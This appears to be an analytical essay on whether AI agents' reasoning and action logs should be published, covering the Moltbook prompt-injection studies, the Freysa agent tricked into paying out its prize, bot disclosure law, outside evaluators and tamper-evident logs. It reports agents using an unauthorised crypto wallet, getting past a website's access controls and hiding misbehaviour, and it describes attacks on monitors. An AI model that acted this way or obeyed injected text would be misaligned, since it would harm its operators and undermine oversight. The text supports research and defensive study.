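They also differ in what they collected. *Agents in the Wild* used an early part of Gautam and colleagues' archive. The program that built the archive fetched at most 36,000 posts a day and missed many comments. Of the posts that had comments according to Moltbook, only 23.8% have any in the archive.

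10a Labs didn't try to measure whether malicious posts had compromised any agents. *Agents in the Wild* sorted the replies to attacks and found that 17.0% discussed the attacks as philosophy, 7.5% warned about or reported them, and 4.9% complied. A reply that sounds compliant doesn't prove that the agent did what the post asked, but it could still be useful to an attacker. One post contained a hidden instruction to reply with a code word and a username, so the replies would have formed a public list of agents that obey hidden text.

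### Whether hostile posts were popular

In *Agents in the Wild*, attack posts averaged a score of 309.3 and 8.0 comments, compared with 51.3 and 3.8 for other posts. The paper concludes that the site rewarded attacks. But four posts with scores from 585,886 to 730,718 raised the average. They received more than half of the attack posts' points, even if all 15,915 matches were separate posts.

Three of the four came from accounts that also appear in *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026). Li found that these accounts and one other had written nearly a third of the comments in the initial data, almost all on 5 February. When two of them commented on the same post, they typically did so 12 seconds apart. This looks like an automated campaign, and its operator may also have inflated the votes, since another post had explained how to exploit a flaw in the voting system. By April, the highest score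 in Gautam and colleagues' archive was only 8,014, perhaps because Moltbook had corrected the votes. The scores are therefore poor evidence that agents are drawn to hostile posts.

### What the unsecured database exposed

The 1.5 million keys exposed at Moltbook were in the site's database, not in agents' posts. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the cloud security company Wiz describes finding, on 31 January, that anyone could read and change the whole database. The founder had said that AI wrote all of Moltbook's code. The keys were login tokens for Moltbook accounts, and a stranger could have used them to post as any agent on the site. The database also held about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys for OpenAI's services. Moltbook fixed the last of the faults about three hours after Wiz reported the first.

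The agents hadn't published any of this. An operator who keeps an agent's log private takes the same risk if the log is in a badly secured database. The exposure of the 1.5 million keys is a good reason to secure databases, but it is irrelevant to whether agents should publish.

The fault makes the posts less trustworthy because, until Moltbook fixed it, anyone could edit any post on the site. Wiz proved this by changing one.

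### Who wrote the posts

Moltbook had no reliable way to check that an account belonged to an AI agent. In early February it began requiring agents to solve a puzzle before posting, but 10a Labs notes that a person can solve it or get a language model to do so. Wiz found only 17,000 owners behind the 1.5 million registered agents, about 88 each, and concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ratio alone doesn't prove this, because one person can own many agents that write their own posts.

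Li tried to separate people from agents by when they posted. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, so their posts should come at fairly even intervals, while a person can prompt an agent at any time. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours give a result of about 0.2. Four gaps of six minutes and one of 19.6 hours have the same average but give a result of about 2. Li treated results below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and results above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were below 0.5 and 54.8% were above 1.

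Timing is an indirect clue to who decides what an account posts, since a script can post a person's words on a schedule and an agent that reacts to events will post irregularly. One account in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) posted 6,384 times in 15 days, which points to automation but not to who chose the content.

Li checked the method against a 44-hour shutdown that followed the security fault. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% were irregular. Li says this is because owners first had to reconnect their scheduled agents by hand. But Li also reports a high share of scheduled agents in the days after the restart, and says this is because they didn't need reconnecting. These explanations contradict each other, so the shutdown supports the method less than it first appears to.

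Li also identified the first accounts to post each of six themes that had made headlines, including claims of consciousness, a lobster-themed religion and manifestos against humanity. None was clearly autonomous, but Li could classify only four of them by timing. Only 15.3% of accounts counted as autonomous, so four chosen at random would include no autonomous account about half the time.

The evidence is better for the phrase "my human", which many agents used for their owners. Moltbook's instructions suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. The phrase appeared in 17.2% of posts before the shutdown and 4.4% afterwards.

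An affectionate or resentful post about an agent's owner could therefore have come from the agent, the owner, the site's suggestions or, for a few days, a stranger who had found the database. Moltbook didn't publish the prompts and action logs that would show a post's source, so a confession on the site is poor evidence that agents are candid in public. *Agents in the Wild* counted 21 pro-human posts for every anti-human one, but reassuring results like this have the same weakness. The studies are more useful on leaks and attacks, because a posted key is exposed and a malicious instruction is dangerous no matter who wrote the post.

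### What became of the site

Posting peaked on 9 February, at 371,085 posts in a day, then settled at 12,000 to 35,000 a day. On 10 March Meta announced that it was buying Moltbook and that the team would join its Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). A Meta spokesperson quoted in The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* praises the founders' idea of connecting agents through "an always-on directory". Gautam and colleagues, whose data run to mid-April, saw no change in posting around the purchase.

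Few agents stayed on Moltbook for long. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (August 2026) found tens of thousands of accounts that lasted less than two weeks but only hundreds that lasted three months or more. Cameron hopes that agents will behave well to protect a long public history, but hardly any acquired one there. It is unclear how active the site is now.

The posts will outlast the accounts because several groups of researchers have published copies. Some of this text may end up in the training data for later models. When Brach and colleagues trained a model on Moltbook posts, its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 37% to 19%. Training it on the same number of posts by people on Reddit lowered the score almost as much, to 21%.

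### Freysa, an agent that people paid to trick

Most attackers on Moltbook wrote for any agent that happened to read them. In an earlier case, a game called Freysa that began on 22 November 2024, many people worked on a single agent whose instructions they could study. Players paid to send messages to the agent, which controlled a pool of cryptocurrency, and they won the pool if they got the agent to hand it over. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* quotes the agent's instructions, under which sending the money would count as failure whatever anyone said.

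The price of a message rose as the game went on, and the last one cost $444.36. Willison (2024) reported that 195 people had sent 482 messages by then. Some had posed as security auditors, and others had argued that a transfer wouldn't break the rules. The winner misled the agent about what one of its tools did.

The published material helped players. According to Hayadan's *The artificial intelligence that gave away $50,000 of its own accord*, Freysa's source code was open, so players knew the agent had two tools, one to approve a transfer and one to reject it. The news site Bitcoinist reports that several other players searched the agent's instructions for loopholes.

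It is less clear whether players learned from one another's failed attempts. None of these accounts shows that the winner built on an earlier message. The winning message was the last of 482 because the game ended as soon as someone succeeded, so its position isn't evidence of learning. Later players also had more reason to prepare carefully, since each message cost them more. Someone with the full set of messages could check whether later ones reused and improved on earlier ones, but a second game in which players couldn't see one another's messages would be a better test.

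Secrecy would have been a weak defence anyway, because the agent could release the whole prize by itself and one mistake was enough to lose it. If ordinary software had limited each payment to $100, the same trick would have cost $100, even if every instruction had been public. An operator who plans to publish an agent's reasoning should first limit what the agent can do when someone fools it.

### Publishing without reading replies

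If Moltbook's agents had only posted and never read the site, the leaks would still have happened, but the attacks in these studies wouldn't have reached them.

Most useful agents also read text from outsiders elsewhere. The history society's agent has to read its email, so a fraudster could study the feed and then email the agent. Freysa illustrates this risk better than Moltbook because its players read the agent's code and instructions before writing to it. Turning off replies almost completely protects an agent that reports on a rain gauge, but does much less for one that answers letters.

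Replies can also reach an agent indirectly. It may find readers' comments when it searches the web, or its operator may paste a reader's suggestion into the prompt. If an agent also stores its memories on a public site and reads them back, anyone who gains edit access to the site can change what the agent remembers. The flaw that Wiz found would have allowed this on Moltbook. Reading from a private master copy would prevent it.

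Delaying publication helps with some of this. If the society's agent posts its reasoning a month late, readers can't use it to interfere with this week's talk. But they can still learn the agent's lasting habits, such as which officer's name it trusts. Removing everything that might help a manipulator would also remove much of what honest readers want to know, including why the agent accepted one request and refused another.

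These cases don't show how much a public record raises the risk. The Moltbook studies didn't measure how often attacks succeeded, and Freysa had no comparison game with secret instructions. The society could test this on a copy of its own agent by asking two groups of volunteers to send it deceptive requests and letting only one group read the agent's past reasoning. If that group succeeded much more often, the society would have a good reason to keep the reasoning private even with replies turned off.

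## What bot disclosure rules require

As of December 2026, the European Union and several American states require operators or developers, with many exceptions, to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. The EU will also require certain systems to keep logs of what they did, but not before December 2027. None of these laws requires anyone to publish an agent's reasoning, though debates about transparency often fail to distinguish these three practices.

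### American state laws

California's bot law, SB 1001, took effect on 1 July 2019 and was the first of its kind in the United States, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019). Its main provision, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, applies only if the bot's user intends to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity. The purpose must be to knowingly deceive that person about the content of a message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

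Suppose the history society were in California and its agent signed its emails "Margaret". If a member asked about the October talk and took Margaret for a volunteer, this law would not cover the exchange, because nobody was selling anything. If the agent sold tickets for a guided walk by claiming to have enjoyed it last summer, the law might apply. Even then, clearly disclosing that Margaret is a bot would protect the society.

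AB 410, a bill to broaden the law, stalled in a Senate committee in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). Other recent state laws don't depend on an intent to deceive, but they cover only some kinds of conversation. A 2025 Maine law bars businesses from using a chatbot in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think it is a person, unless they clearly disclose that it isn't. Utah mainly requires businesses to disclose that a consumer is talking to an AI if the consumer asks. New York and California also passed laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. New York's requires a reminder that the chatbot isn't human at least every three hours during long conversations. An agent that posts its thoughts on a social network and sells nothing would fall outside most of these laws.

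### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between a system's provider, which develops and supplies it under its own name, and its deployer, which uses it. Article 50 of the Act, *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, requires providers to design systems so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

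The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this duty to agents that make bookings, handle correspondence or post on social media. If a provider can't tell in advance whether an agent will deal with people, it must design the agent to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. An agent must also disclose the person it is acting for, a requirement MJ Rathbun would have failed because its operator stayed anonymous.

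The requirement to name that person has a weaker legal basis than the requirement to disclose being an AI, because only the second is in Article 50 itself. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Commenting on the May draft, Conventus Law noted that the Act never uses the word "agent" and that the Commission had gone further than the Act's text.

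Under the guidelines, an agent can disclose what it is with a label at the top of an email. A notice that appears only in the terms and conditions, behind a link or in hidden data isn't enough, and neither is a vague word like "assistant". The agent must also identify itself if someone asks what it is or seems confused about it. A line in Void's profile might therefore not be enough for someone who first encounters it partway through a conversation.

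If the history society subscribes to a finished agent, the company that sells it is the provider and must build in the disclosure. If the society assembles its own agent and runs it under its own name, it probably becomes a provider too. The Act exempts purely personal use by deployers, but not by providers. A hobbyist who builds an agent from free software and runs it might therefore have to make it identify itself. The position of hobbyists is less clear, though, because the guidelines' example of a builder who uses its own system is an organisation.

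Public journals can fall under another part of Article 50. Deployers must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, such as politics, health or local government. If the society's agent wrote a journal entry about the council's plan to close the town archive, the entry would need a label. The society could leave the label off if it took editorial responsibility for the entry and someone with relevant knowledge checked the substance, including the facts, and not just the spelling.

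An automatic feed doesn't qualify for that exception, because nobody reviews the text before it goes online. Labelling takes little effort, so avoiding it is not a good reason to give up an automatic feed.

### Logging rules and their new dates

The AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include many used in recruitment, education, credit and policing, and safety components of products such as medical devices. According to *Record keeping*, an online guide to the Act, deployers will have to keep these logs for at least six months. The history society's agent almost certainly isn't high-risk when it answers letters about talks, but it could become high-risk if the society used it to sort job applications.

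These logging rules are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them in July 2026, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Duty under the AI Act | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Label unreviewed text on public matters | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
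| Mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems, 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| Keep logs for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Keep logs for high-risk AI in the products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

If a system is already on the market when the logging rules begin to apply, the rules cover it only if its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

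Article 12 requires records that help people identify risks and monitor how a system is working. Its most detailed list covers systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database the software searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. These records all belong in an action log. The article doesn't require a record of the system's reasoning, and it doesn't require the provider or deployer to make the log public, though authorities can ask to see it.

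Article 86 is the closest the Act comes to requiring published reasons. It lets people ask for an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that seriously affects them. The deployer must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision, but only to the person who asked, and it doesn't have to quote the model's chain of thought. A chain of thought often leaves out what influenced an answer, so a deployer who just pasted it in might not be explaining the decision.

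### What platforms ask of automated accounts

Platforms can set stricter rules than the law and enforce them by closing accounts. Their rules also cover hobbyists, whom much of the legislation leaves out. In 2025, X's developer policy required anyone running a bot through its API to state clearly what the account was and who was responsible for it. The Commission now wants something close to this from agents.

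GitHub's terms at that time required a human to create every account. They allowed "machine accounts" for automated work if a person accepted the terms for the account and took responsibility for its actions. This gives GitHub someone to hold responsible but doesn't identify that person to other users. A maintainer who receives an abusive message from such an account may have no way to reach its owner except through GitHub.

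Bluesky's developer guidance told bots to interact only with people who had tagged them. This protects people from unwanted replies but doesn't require bots to declare that they are automated. Bluesky's terms already forbid deceptive agents, according to a proposal for disclosure records on its network. That ban is weaker than a duty to disclose, because an agent that never mentions it is automated may not be deceiving anyone on purpose.

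The English Wikipedia has had some of the strictest rules. A bot's operator needed approval from a group of experienced editors before running it, and had to use a separate account with a name that showed it was automated. Other editors could see who ran the bot and ask them to stop it. Wikipedia also keeps a public history of every edit, so a bot there has an action log that its operator didn't write and can't quietly change. The policy encouraged operators to publish their bots' source code but didn't require it. A traditional bot follows its code, so reading the code helps you understand its behaviour far better than reading a language model's software would.

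Bots can therefore be quite accountable without publishing any reasoning. Wikipedia's editors can see what a bot did, undo it and contact someone who can switch it off. This works partly because everything a bot does to an article happens on Wikipedia. But when an agent reads email, searches the web and then posts on Bluesky, Bluesky records only the post.

### A disclosure record for Bluesky's network

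In January 2026 penny.hailey.at, an AI agent on Bluesky, published *AI Agent Disclosure for ATProto*, which proposes a standard way for agents to declare that they are AI. Each agent would publish one record at a fixed address in its public repository. Other people's software could then look up any account and filter, block or seek out agents. An account called kira had already published a working example. Only the first three fields in the table would be compulsory.

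| Field | What the agent declares | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| isAI | That the account is an AI | From its behaviour, though not with certainty |
| operator | The account of the responsible person or organisation | By asking that account |
| capabilities | What it can do, such as post, follow or search the web | Partly, because posts and follows are public but searches aren't |
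| model | The underlying model, such as "Claude" | Hardly at all |
| purpose | What the agent is for | By comparing it with the agent's posts |
| autonomyLevel | Supervised, semi-autonomous or autonomous | Hardly at all, though the timing of posts may give hints |
| limitations | What it can't or won't do | Only by catching it breaking one |
| createdAt | When the agent published the record | By watching the network's live stream |
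| version | Which version of the template it uses | By comparing the record with the template |

The operator field is the most useful one for anyone with a complaint, but an agent could name an unrelated account, because the record's digital signature proves only that the record came from the agent's own repository. Requiring the operator's account to publish a matching record that names the agent would fix this. The operator could still use a pseudonym, in which case people could write to the operator but might not be able to take them to court.

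The autonomy levels are broad. A supervised agent needs a person's approval before each action. A semi-autonomous agent acts independently within set limits, with a person available to oversee it. An autonomous agent needs very little human involvement. MJ Rathbun's operator, who sent it occasional short messages, could plausibly have chosen either of the last two levels. Scott Shambaugh would have learned little from that choice about whether anyone had ordered the attack on him.

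Penny's example of the limitations field mixes different kinds of claim. It lists "cannot DM" and "no image generation" beside a statement that a human reviews reports before the agent submits them. A reader can't tell whether the software blocks private messages or the prompt only includes an instruction not to send them. The review of reports is a promise about what a person will do. A more useful record would state how the operator enforces each limit.

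Penny acknowledges that the record relies on honest self-reporting, but argues that it would let trustworthy agents distinguish themselves. Some fields would do this better than others. An agent can lose followers by admitting it is an AI, so the admission is fairly believable. Claiming that a careful human reviews everything carries no such risk and makes the agent look better, so a dishonest operator would gladly claim it too. Readers can't infer anything from a missing record, since the account could belong to a person, a deceptive agent or an operator who has never heard of the standard.

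The record also wouldn't satisfy the EU's guidelines by itself, because ordinary users don't see machine-readable data. An app would have to turn it into a visible label. None of its nine fields covers whether the agent keeps a log, which of its records are public or who selects them. Adding a field for each would help readers judge a feed like Central's, which at first included thoughts and memories but no tool calls.

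### Identifiers that others can verify

Researchers have proposed ways to identify agents without relying as much on what the agents say about themselves. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) treats identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as separate measures. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) suggests giving each running instance of a system an identifier, which anyone dealing with it could use to look up relevant information. Two agents built on the same model would have different identifiers, so a person harmed by one of them could report that particular agent, and an investigator could then ask its operator for the private log.

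Digital signatures can make such an identifier hard to fake. The agent's software signs each request to a website with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a matching public key. Someone who copies the agent's name still can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. The Commission's guidelines suggest that the EU's planned digital identity wallets could hold similar proof of who an agent is and what it has permission to do.

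Few companies had adopted anything like this by the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents from companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The researchers read public documents, tried demonstrations where they could and asked the companies for corrections.

| What developers documented | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No default disclosure that the agent is an AI | 21 |
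| Stable names and internet addresses by which websites can recognise the agent | 7 |
| Requests that look like those of an ordinary Chrome browser | 6 |
| Cryptographically signed web requests | 1 |
| Detailed action traces with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces | 6 |

The agent that signed its requests was ChatGPT Agent. Its signature lets a website confirm that a visit came from OpenAI's product, but doesn't identify the customer using it. If the history society's agent used the product to fill in a form, the signature would not show the website's owner that the form came from the society.

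Staufer and colleagues conclude that most agents don't disclose that they are AI by default, which is a little stronger than their evidence supports. They found no documented disclosure for 21 agents, but they didn't test how the agents behaved, and only four companies sent substantive comments. The count ends seven months before Article 50 began to apply, so some of these companies may have added disclosures since. Businesses that use agent-building platforms often had to arrange disclosure themselves, which fits poorly with a law that puts the duty on the provider.

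The ten agents with visible reasoning show it to the customer using them, though some of that text is probably a provider's summary. None of the laws require even that much. Companies seem to have a much stronger commercial reason to let customers watch an agent work than to tell the strangers it deals with that it is an agent.

### How disclosure affects trust

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that people who admit to using AI are trusted less. The research included 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, according to Verdict. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students' trust fell by 16% when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading, investors' trust in a firm fell by 18% when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%.

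Schilke and Reimann found that neither rewording the disclosure nor making it compulsory prevented the loss of trust. The loss was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate. The researchers attribute it to people seeing the use of AI as less legitimate, because it departs from how they think the work ought to be done.

These experiments tested people who used AI, so they apply more directly to an operator than to a bot that says it is a bot. A 2019 field experiment by Luo and colleagues is closer to the bot's situation. A financial company used a voice chatbot to phone more than 6,000 customers and offer them loans. The bot sold as well as skilled staff when it didn't identify itself, but purchases fell by about 80% when it said at the start that it was a machine. The temptation to hide a bot may therefore be strongest in sales, one of the two areas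 California chose to regulate.

The amount of detail in a disclosure may also affect trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026) compared news articles that had no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Trust fell only with the detailed version, although about two-thirds of the participants said they preferred it. The study had 40 participants, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that publishing an agent's full reasoning could reduce trust in its operator more than a simple label would.

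Less trust isn't always bad. If the society's members assume that a careful volunteer checked the date of a talk, perhaps they should check it themselves when they learn that an agent did it. None of these results shows whether people who trusted the work less judged it more accurately. But any loss of trust gives an operator who wants customers or followers a reason not to disclose that an agent did the work.

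Not disclosing AI use is risky, because people who find out later trust the user even less than if they had been told, Schilke and Reimann write in an article the University of Arizona republished. Suppose an operator has 100 points of trust while readers believe a person writes its posts, 80 if it discloses the agent, and 60 if someone exposes it. The drop to 80 matches the graphic designers' 20%, but the 60 is invented. With a 10% chance of exposure, staying silent averages 96 points, which is better than the 80 from disclosure. The two choices are equal at a 50% chance of exposure.

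Operators have more reason to be honest about running a bot when they are more likely to be exposed for hiding it. Signed requests, public action logs and platform checks for automation would all make exposure more likely. A fine would also encourage honesty, but only if operators expected to get caught. A voluntary disclosure record does little by itself, because operators with something to hide can choose not to publish one, and those who do publish one may lose followers to rivals who don't.

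## Ways of publishing part of the record

An operator can choose a middle course between posting everything and keeping everything private: withhold or delay some records, limit who can read them, or let someone else read them and report on them.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can check | What they can't check | What it still exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log without reasoning | What the agent did and when | Why it did it | Names, messages and habits in the log |
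| Delayed release | The same as with a live feed, but later | Whether something is going wrong now | Anything that stays sensitive, such as a diagnosis |
| Gated access | Almost everything, if the operator approves them | Whether the operator turned away its critics | Whatever an approved reader leaks |
| Outside evaluator | Whether an informed reader agrees with the operator | The evidence, if the operator redacts it | A second copy that someone could steal |
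| Incident reports | How particular failures happened | How many failures the operator left out | Methods that others could copy |
| Review before posting | The entries the reviewer approved | What the reviewer removed | Whatever the reviewer missed |

Reviewing entries before posting them works for a weekly newsletter like Claude's Corner, but few operators could review thousands of actions a day. Readers would at least know how much is missing if operators published the number of entries they held back.

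### What an action log can reveal

DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, had received about 20 edits in a decade before OpenAI's agents began writing on it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there. The pages had been deleted, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history. The day after they published their findings, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

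This is good evidence for publishing actions even without reasoning. An operator's own action log would cover more than the history on a single site, but it would include every private message the agent sent, so the operator would have more to remove before publishing it.

### The AI Village's dataset

Anyone can watch the AI Village on its website, but researchers who want the whole archive have to apply. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* includes about 1.14 million turns of computer use with screenshots, 165,000 memory records and 123,000 chat messages. Staff read each application. Applicants must describe their plans and agree not to try to identify anyone in the data or to train AI systems on it without written permission. They must also cite the project and report what they publish.

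The project replaces any keys and passwords it finds, but calls this a best effort and asks readers to report any it missed. It also removes encrypted blocks of reasoning, which researchers have decoded in other public files. The dataset omits the exact prompts, though the project may release them to vetted researchers.

A researcher who can't see the prompts could mistake a change in the software for a change in an agent's character. If the agents began writing longer memories, for instance, staff might have told them to. The project therefore supplies a dated list of changes to prompts, tools and memory. It also advises researchers to treat an agent's account of events as a claim and check it against the screenshots.

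Much of this material is already on the website, so the application process does little to keep it secret. It mainly lets the project set conditions on the convenient copy and know who is using it. If someone breaks the ban on training, the project at least has their name and can cite the agreement they broke.

### When an evaluator sees more than the public

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives a similar reason for using outside evaluators. It wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or competitors, so it gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish their conclusions.

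METR's assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is the most thorough example so far. METR's team, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

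When METR wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR reports that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

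Readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust, but they know how much. Disclosing what was left out can also reassure them. After METR evaluated GPT-5, Sato, who worked on the evaluation, listed what the published version omitted. The list included some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and none of the omissions affected the conclusions.

Access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report also let METR make a calculation that the public couldn't. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its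 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed low catastrophic risks, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

That assessment covered a company's research rather than one agent's log, but evaluators can read agents' reasoning under similar terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought for its first Frontier Risk Report. The companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the report, according to METR's explanation, which is reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

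Evaluators can also test the systems meant to catch misbehaviour. METR's *Updates* page reports that a staff member from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring of agents and found several new weaknesses. Publishing those weaknesses straight away would have helped any person or agent trying to avoid the monitors.

This kind of access takes a lot of work and depends on the company's continued cooperation. The Anthropic assessment took more than 27 weeks of one person's work, which no hobbyist could arrange for a side project. Evaluators can also be attacked. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for public models in March and tried to reach internal data through an exposed address in May. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

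### Incident reports and their delays

After the wiki episode came out, Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had called it "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents. By mid-October, OpenAI had described 19 cases of misbehaviour on a public page. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the latest incidents all happened in June, but that OpenAI didn't learn of three of them until August or September.

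The reports include some of the agents' reasoning. In one case, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that testers hadn't given it and used it to pay for something. In its chain of thought, the model questioned whether it had permission, then argued that the "funds could be stolen anytime" and were "effectively abandoned". An action log would have shown the unauthorised payment but not this reasoning.

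However, OpenAI chooses the cases and the extracts. Outsiders can't tell how many incidents it left out, and it can't report the ones it never noticed. The total is also a poor measure of how agents' behavior is changing. OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation runs, so it may find more incidents next year even if its agents behave better.

In another case, an agent got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. OpenAI didn't name the website. Publishing the full log would let outsiders check the story, but it might also show them how to get in. OpenAI could instead send the log privately to the website's owner, who could then publicly confirm that OpenAI's story was accurate.

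A planned delay also has a drawback, which grows as AI progress speeds up. Anthropic's August risk report covered events only up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi thought this gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, a one-month delay now leaves out about as much progress as a two-month delay used to.

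### How to make later edits visible

All these arrangements let the operator change the record before anyone else sees it. A tamper-evident log lets others detect such changes even if the entries stay unpublished. It relies on a hash, a short code that a program calculates from text. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and it is practically impossible to find a second text with the same hash.

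Suppose the history society's agent makes three log entries while correcting the time of the October talk. For each entry, the software joins the text, a new random number and the previous entry's hash, then hashes the result. The codes below are made up and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Text | Random number | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.02: read a member's email about the talk | 4417 | none | a3f1 |
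| 2 | 9.03: opened the calendar and found 7.30 pm | 9052 | a3f1 | 7c08 |
| 3 | 9.04: changed the events page to 7.30 pm | 2286 | 7c08 | e95b |

The society immediately publishes a3f1, 7c08 and e95b where it can't alter them, and keeps everything else private. The random numbers stop outsiders from confirming guesses about the private text. Without them, someone who suspected that the agent had opened the calendar at 9.03 could hash that sentence with a3f1 and see whether the result was 7c08. In real use, the random numbers have to be long enough that nobody can try every possibility.

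Six months later, an auditor asks for the log. The society hands over the texts and random numbers, and the auditor recalculates the hashes. If someone at the society has changed entry 2 to say that the agent also asked the secretary, the auditor might get 51d4 instead of 7c08. The hash for entry 3 won't match either, because it depends on the one before. Deleting entry 2 would also break the chain. The society could recalculate the hashes in its own copy to hide the change, but they wouldn't match the published ones.

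Because each hash depends on all the earlier entries, the society could publish only the last one each evening and still make later changes to any of the day's entries detectable. The society could also show the auditor one entry at a time. To check entry 3, the auditor needs only its text, its random number and 7c08, so the email from the member who is going into hospital can stay private. If that member asks the society to erase entry 1, it can destroy the text and random number but keep a3f1, and the later entries will still pass the check. A dishonest operator could remove an embarrassing entry in the same way, but the auditor would see that one was missing.

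The software has to calculate and publish the hashes where the agent can't interfere. Otherwise the agent could change an entry before anyone had a hash to compare it with. METR argued in October that, as AIs start to cover up misbehaviour, developers should protect their logging and monitoring tools as carefully as any critical security system.

### What the hashes can't prove

A matching hash proves that an entry hasn't changed since the society published the hash, but not that the entry was true. If the agent changed the page because of an email in the chairman's name but its reasoning mentioned only the calendar, the hash of that misleading entry would still match.

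*Traxia* (Dogah, 2026) proposes a platform of the same name where AI research agents would publish papers, each with a complete reasoning trace. Dogah accepts that no outsider can be sure a trace is the reasoning the agent actually followed, and calls this the "trace fidelity problem". The platform would make faking harder by requiring a plausible chain of steps for every claim, rewarding other agents with reputation for finding flaws, and taking reputation from anyone who had vouched for a fraudulent paper. Dogah concedes that an agent capable of good research could also fake a trace convincingly.

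Traxia's scoring system could encourage agents to invent traces. It gives each paper a score from 0 to 1, with a weight of 0.4 for the author's confidence in its claims, 0.35 for replication and 0.25 for how complete the trace is. Dogah's worked example, about social media and depression among students in Ghana, scores about 0.74, but would score about 0.49 without a trace. An invented trace that followed the required format would add the same 0.25 unless a reviewer caught it. Dogah anticipates that agents may pad their traces to raise their scores, but has not yet tested the defences against this.

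Dogah expects a full solution to need cryptographic commitments that the model's own infrastructure makes while it runs. FlashProve, a prototype, does part of this. A provider first commits to a particular model, then supplies a mathematical proof that this model produced a given response (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). If providers applied this to reasoning, an operator couldn't pass off a person's writing as the agent's thoughts. The overhead, which Pogorelec puts at 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), makes it impractical for a busy agent for now. Even without that overhead, a proof would show only that the model wrote the text, which might still be a rationalisation.

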